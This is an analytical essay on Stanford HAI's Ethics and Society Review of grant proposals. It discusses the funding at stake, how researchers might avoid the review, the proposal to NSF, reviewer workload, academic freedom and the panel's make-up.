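The ESR can hold up a grant, but that only matters to researchers who want the grant. Bernstein and colleagues use this point to answer the worry about academic freedom, arguing that researchers "are still free to pursue their research through other funding sources." That is a reasonable answer, but it also means researchers can avoid the review. The panel can't ask much of researchers who can easily find money elsewhere, while its opinions could limit what other researchers study.

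### How much money is at stake

In its 2026 call for seed grants, Stanford HAI offers about 25 awards of up to $75,000 for one year. An 8% infrastructure charge leaves at most $69,444 for research. HAI's sample budget puts a quarter-time research assistant at $18,000 for two quarters, so a seed grant pays for little research. It is probably enough to get a professor to write a page, answer some emails and accept an inexpensive design constraint. It is much less likely to persuade a team to collect a new dataset from people the project had left out, which could use up the whole award.

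Competition gives the panel some extra leverage. According to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026), 272 teams competed in the previous round and 29 won a total of $2.17 million. A team this close to an award has good reason to cooperate. Other funding may also be getting scarcer. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* reports that many researchers are losing the resources they need to test new ideas.

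The Hoffman-Yee grants are much larger, at up to $500,000 each in the first year. Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants* reports that seven teams won a total of $3.5 million in November 2026. The finalists in the 2024 round went through the ESR (Stanford HAI, 2024). Winners can later compete for up to $2 million more, and Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025* (2025) names five teams from the 2024 round that won this further funding. HAI chooses among them using a progress report, a public presentation and a private interview, but its 2026 announcement describes no role for the ESR in that decision. This is a missed opportunity, because HAI still holds four-fifths of the possible award when the researchers have a year of work to show.

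The ESR and Stanford HAI scholars told the NSF that the review had covered $67 million in research funds, but they gave no breakdown. The figure is almost certainly not money that HAI had paid out, since HAI says it has distributed $50 million in total since 2018. Stanford HAI (2025) put its seed grants since the institute's founding at about $14 million, and the Hoffman-Yee total was a little over $20 million in 2024. Together these are about half of $67 million, and some of the seed money predates the ESR.

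The scholars may have counted the most that each team could receive. For example, 23 Hoffman-Yee proposals at $2.5 million each and 137 seed proposals at $75,000 each would total about $68 million. If they counted this way, a few large proposals account for most of the total, and most teams had far less at stake than the average suggests.

### Money from elsewhere

HAI says its first seed grants, about $14 million in total, attracted another $25 million in outside funding. If that is right, a review of a small grant can influence a much larger project. For example, a team that uses its seed year to design a sensor that stores data only on the user's device may well keep that design when a bigger funder takes over.

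But the ESR requirement applies to HAI's award and does not automatically extend to the outside money. The next funder may not know what the team promised, and the team could use the new grant to build the version that worried the panel. HAI also doesn't explain how it counted the $25 million, and successful researchers would probably have raised some of it anyway.

Researchers can also avoid the ESR by applying to other funders, and the Data Ethics Club worried that they would choose whichever had the easiest review. There is no sign of this on a large scale, since HAI described its latest completed seed round as its most competitive yet. The grantees in the first-year survey were willing to go through the review again, but the survey did not cover researchers who had chosen not to apply.

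Researchers could also keep applying to HAI without sending the panel their riskier projects. A professor with several projects could submit the one least likely to raise concerns and find another funder for the rest. HAI would still receive plenty of applications, but the ESR would review fewer of the projects that most needed it.

### The proposal to the National Science Foundation

One solution is for a major public funder to ask the same questions. Applicants to NSF already write a Broader Impacts statement about how their work could benefit society. In their 2024 letter, the ESR and Stanford HAI scholars suggested that NSF also ask how the work could cause harm, and that reviewers consider how well qualified the team is to reduce it. NSF could add one or two reviewers to an existing panel for this, which the scholars thought might take less time than setting up a separate process.

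Congress had already required something similar in Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which directs NSF to bring ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its review of proposals. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Research Ethics*, gave NSF until August 2024 to revise its instructions. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks to society and ways to reduce them, or state that none are apparent. The Stanford scholars were responding to NSF's request for advice on this section, which it published on August 27, 2024, after the deadline had passed.

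FASEB, a federation of American biological and biomedical societies, instead advised NSF to assess social and ethical risks through a uniform process outside merit review. It pointed out that NSF chooses panel members for their knowledge of a scientific field, so they may be poor judges of these risks. The extra reviewers in the Stanford plan would supply the missing expertise, but a separate process would make it easier to keep a project's social risks from affecting its scientific score.

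The Stanford proposal appears to have had no effect so far. NSF did amend its proposal guide, but to carry out a different section of the same Act, one that limits funding for universities with Confucius Institute agreements. In April 2026, NSF's governing body, the National Science Board (2026), found the two existing criteria, Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts, appropriate. NSF could still add a question about harm under Broader Impacts, but the finding gives it little reason to do so soon.

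NSF is now replacing the whole guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) listed important changes in the first draft, including new rules on research security and the termination of grants. The list was selective, but it did not include a general question about harm to society. NSF then issued a revised draft and accepted comments on it until November 27, 2026. FASEB (2026) praised that draft for reducing administrative burden in several places, which suggests that it would not be easy to win support for a new required statement.

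### The cost in time

The ESR asks applicants to write only a page. None of the grantees Bernstein and colleagues interviewed wanted a shorter statement, and one thought a shorter one would take more work. A social scientist called the statement "more burden" but considered it worthwhile. Bernstein told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that he had expected substantial complaints about red tape and was surprised by how willing people were to return.

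Unsuccessful applicants might be less pleased. If all 272 teams in the last completed seed round wrote a statement, more than 200 of them probably got no response from the panel, which sees only the proposals that HAI wants to fund. Some may have learned from writing the statement, but the evaluation did not include applicants HAI had rejected.

Repeated rounds of review can also become tedious. One grantee who had to respond more than once said the final round felt "a little bit like busy work" and could not see how the ESR differed from an IRB. That confusion was common in the first year, when 14 of the 35 seed-grant statements raised matters that an IRB should cover. Bernstein and colleagues suggest replacing some written exchanges with conversations, but acknowledge this would take more of the panel's time.

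Grantees also asked for more guidance, such as examples, a workshop or a training module. Bernstein and colleagues had the impression that many who asked had not spent time on the existing materials.

The founders have not published how many hours panelists work. The first-year panel appears to have had 15 members, since 14 agreed to let the researchers analyze their reviews and one declined. With at least two readers for each of the 41 proposals, each panelist would have read five or six, attended a meeting, and taken a second look at any project that had to respond. Professors can probably manage this once a year, but Magnus called scaling the biggest challenge, contrasting 35 or 40 proposals with "400 or 4,000."

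Bernstein and colleagues proposed that staff, postdoctoral scholars or graduate students read the proposals first. They estimated that this could halve the number that faculty review, because many projects pose no substantial risk to society. With 400 proposals, faculty would still have 200 to read, almost five times as many as in the first year.

Having staff read proposals first could also weaken the review. Panelists often raised new issues even in proposals they cleared without an iteration, and staff would not send low-risk proposals like these to the faculty. The staff could still write comments and offer a consultation, but a graduate student may miss issues that a physician or historian would notice.

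Waeiss and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals requires "substantial peer labor" and can delay grants. They also warned that a larger process could become a perfunctory checklist. The founders had started looking for ways to reduce the demands on faculty in 2021, so the problem has proved hard to solve.

### Academic freedom

Some of the engineers whom Bernstein and colleagues interviewed were uneasy about giving the ESR power to reject projects. One worried that HAI would end up with "a weighted score" combining scientific merit and social good. Another said that ethical concerns about the results of research can make the work more important to do. A third would stop a project only for strong reasons, such as evidence that it was already harming people.

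HAI's selection criteria give the first engineer some grounds for concern. In its 2026 seed call, HAI lists a project's likelihood of having a positive impact alongside its intellectual merit and the ESR's recommendations, but doesn't explain how it weighs them. HAI would presumably consider social benefit even without the ESR, because its mission is to promote human-centered AI. But it could separate these judgments more clearly. Under Horizon 2020, as Buljan and colleagues explain, the European Research Council scored proposals on excellence alone, and ethics review usually came afterward.

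Most grantees were comfortable with letting the panel reject proposals. No one in the survey expressed moderate or strong disagreement with the idea, and 11 of the 16 interviewees supported it to some degree for especially problematic proposals. Five of the 11 wanted the panel to start with discussion and reject a project only if the researchers still refused to engage after a set, documented point. An earth scientist said that investigators often aren't qualified to weigh harms against benefits, and saw an expert panel as a safeguard for researchers as well as the public. But the panel had supported all of these people's projects, and someone who had lost a grant might have felt differently.

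The fear of rejection has some basis, since at least one panelist wanted to veto several first-year projects. None of them was vetoed, and HAI keeps the final decision. So far the ESR has affected researchers' freedom more through the promises it obtains than through rejections. The stress-sensing team's promise to discuss privacy in its papers was a mild condition, and most readers would welcome the discussion. Still, a university panel got researchers who were waiting for money to make a promise about the content of their future publications, and another panel could use the same method to promote a more contentious view.

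Some members of the Data Ethics Club also objected more generally to limiting research because of its possible harms. They thought it too complicated to ask about the implications of every scientific advance, and preferred to hold people responsible for misuse. They gave the example of the mathematician David Hilbert, who they thought was not to blame for the nuclear bomb just because his work on abstract spaces helped make it possible. The group also discussed the cryptographer Philip Rogaway, who argues that cryptography "rearranges power" and therefore has a moral dimension. The Hilbert example is persuasive for pure mathematics but much less so for a workplace stress sensor, whose most obvious buyers are employers.

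Bernstein and colleagues recognize that their reply about other funders might not hold if reviews like theirs became widespread. They write that they can't make "unilateral promises" about academic freedom, and recommend that the ESR publish the principles it uses. But they also say that how much mitigation is enough remains an open question, which is what a researcher with a controversial project would most want to know.

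If most funders adopted such reviews, a theorist who needs only time and a computer could carry on without a grant, but a robotics lab could not. If each funder had its own panel, a researcher rejected by one could try another. That would protect unpopular research, but it would also allow the shopping around that worried the Data Ethics Club. If the funders all accepted one panel's decision, researchers could not shop around, but a single bad decision could deny a project funding almost everywhere.

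This defense therefore works for a review at one university institute but not for a national system, which would need a much narrower power to reject proposals. It could require every applicant to discuss possible harms, but refuse money only for a specific and serious harm, with written reasons and an appeal to people outside the panel. The panel would lose some leverage over researchers who gave poor answers, but that seems acceptable when they have no other source of funding.

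### Who gets to judge

Bernstein and colleagues also say that a panel of respected faculty from across the university should decide what is ethical, so that researchers who dislike a decision will at least know that the people behind it are "reputable and considerate." This gives a teacher or a patient little reason to trust the panel, though it may satisfy a Stanford professor. The Data Ethics Club objected that the people the research could affect had no part in the decisions, and that each proposal had few reviewers.

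For eight first-year proposals, panelists raised the need to include relevant stakeholders or diverse perspectives. Waeiss and colleagues believe that communities at risk should have the power to protect their interests, but they warn that consultation takes up those communities' time and that researchers can easily consult the wrong group. These are good reasons to be careful about requiring every project to consult a community, but weaker reasons to limit the panel to university faculty and staff. For example, a patient advocate could help with the medical proposals without claiming to represent all patients.

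One of the paper's authors was a dean who supervised some of the researchers and panelists, and the team kept that author away from the raw evaluation data. The 2024 letter to NSF lists Satz as both a dean and an ESR co-chair. No one has reported pressure on applicants, but a similar rule would be sensible when a chair negotiates with researchers over their grants.

The panelists don't always agree on what counts as an ethical problem. Sociologists, for instance, may treat a flawed method as an ethical issue because wrong conclusions can mislead policymakers. A panel that takes this view could end up repeating the scientific review. In the first year, though, panelists questioned the method or merit of only two seed proposals.

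It is also unclear whether a different pair of panelists would treat the same proposal the same way. Bernstein and colleagues say evidence from the first year suggests the level of concern would be similar, but they give no figures and call for a study.

Some disagreement between panelists is useful, since the ESR pairs people with different expertise so that they notice different problems. But the panelists' scores help determine which teams must respond before they get their money, and that shouldn't depend on which colleagues happened to read the proposal. The ESR could test whether it does by sending ten proposals a year to a second pair of panelists and seeing whether both pairs would have asked for a response. That would add only twenty readings to the panel's work.
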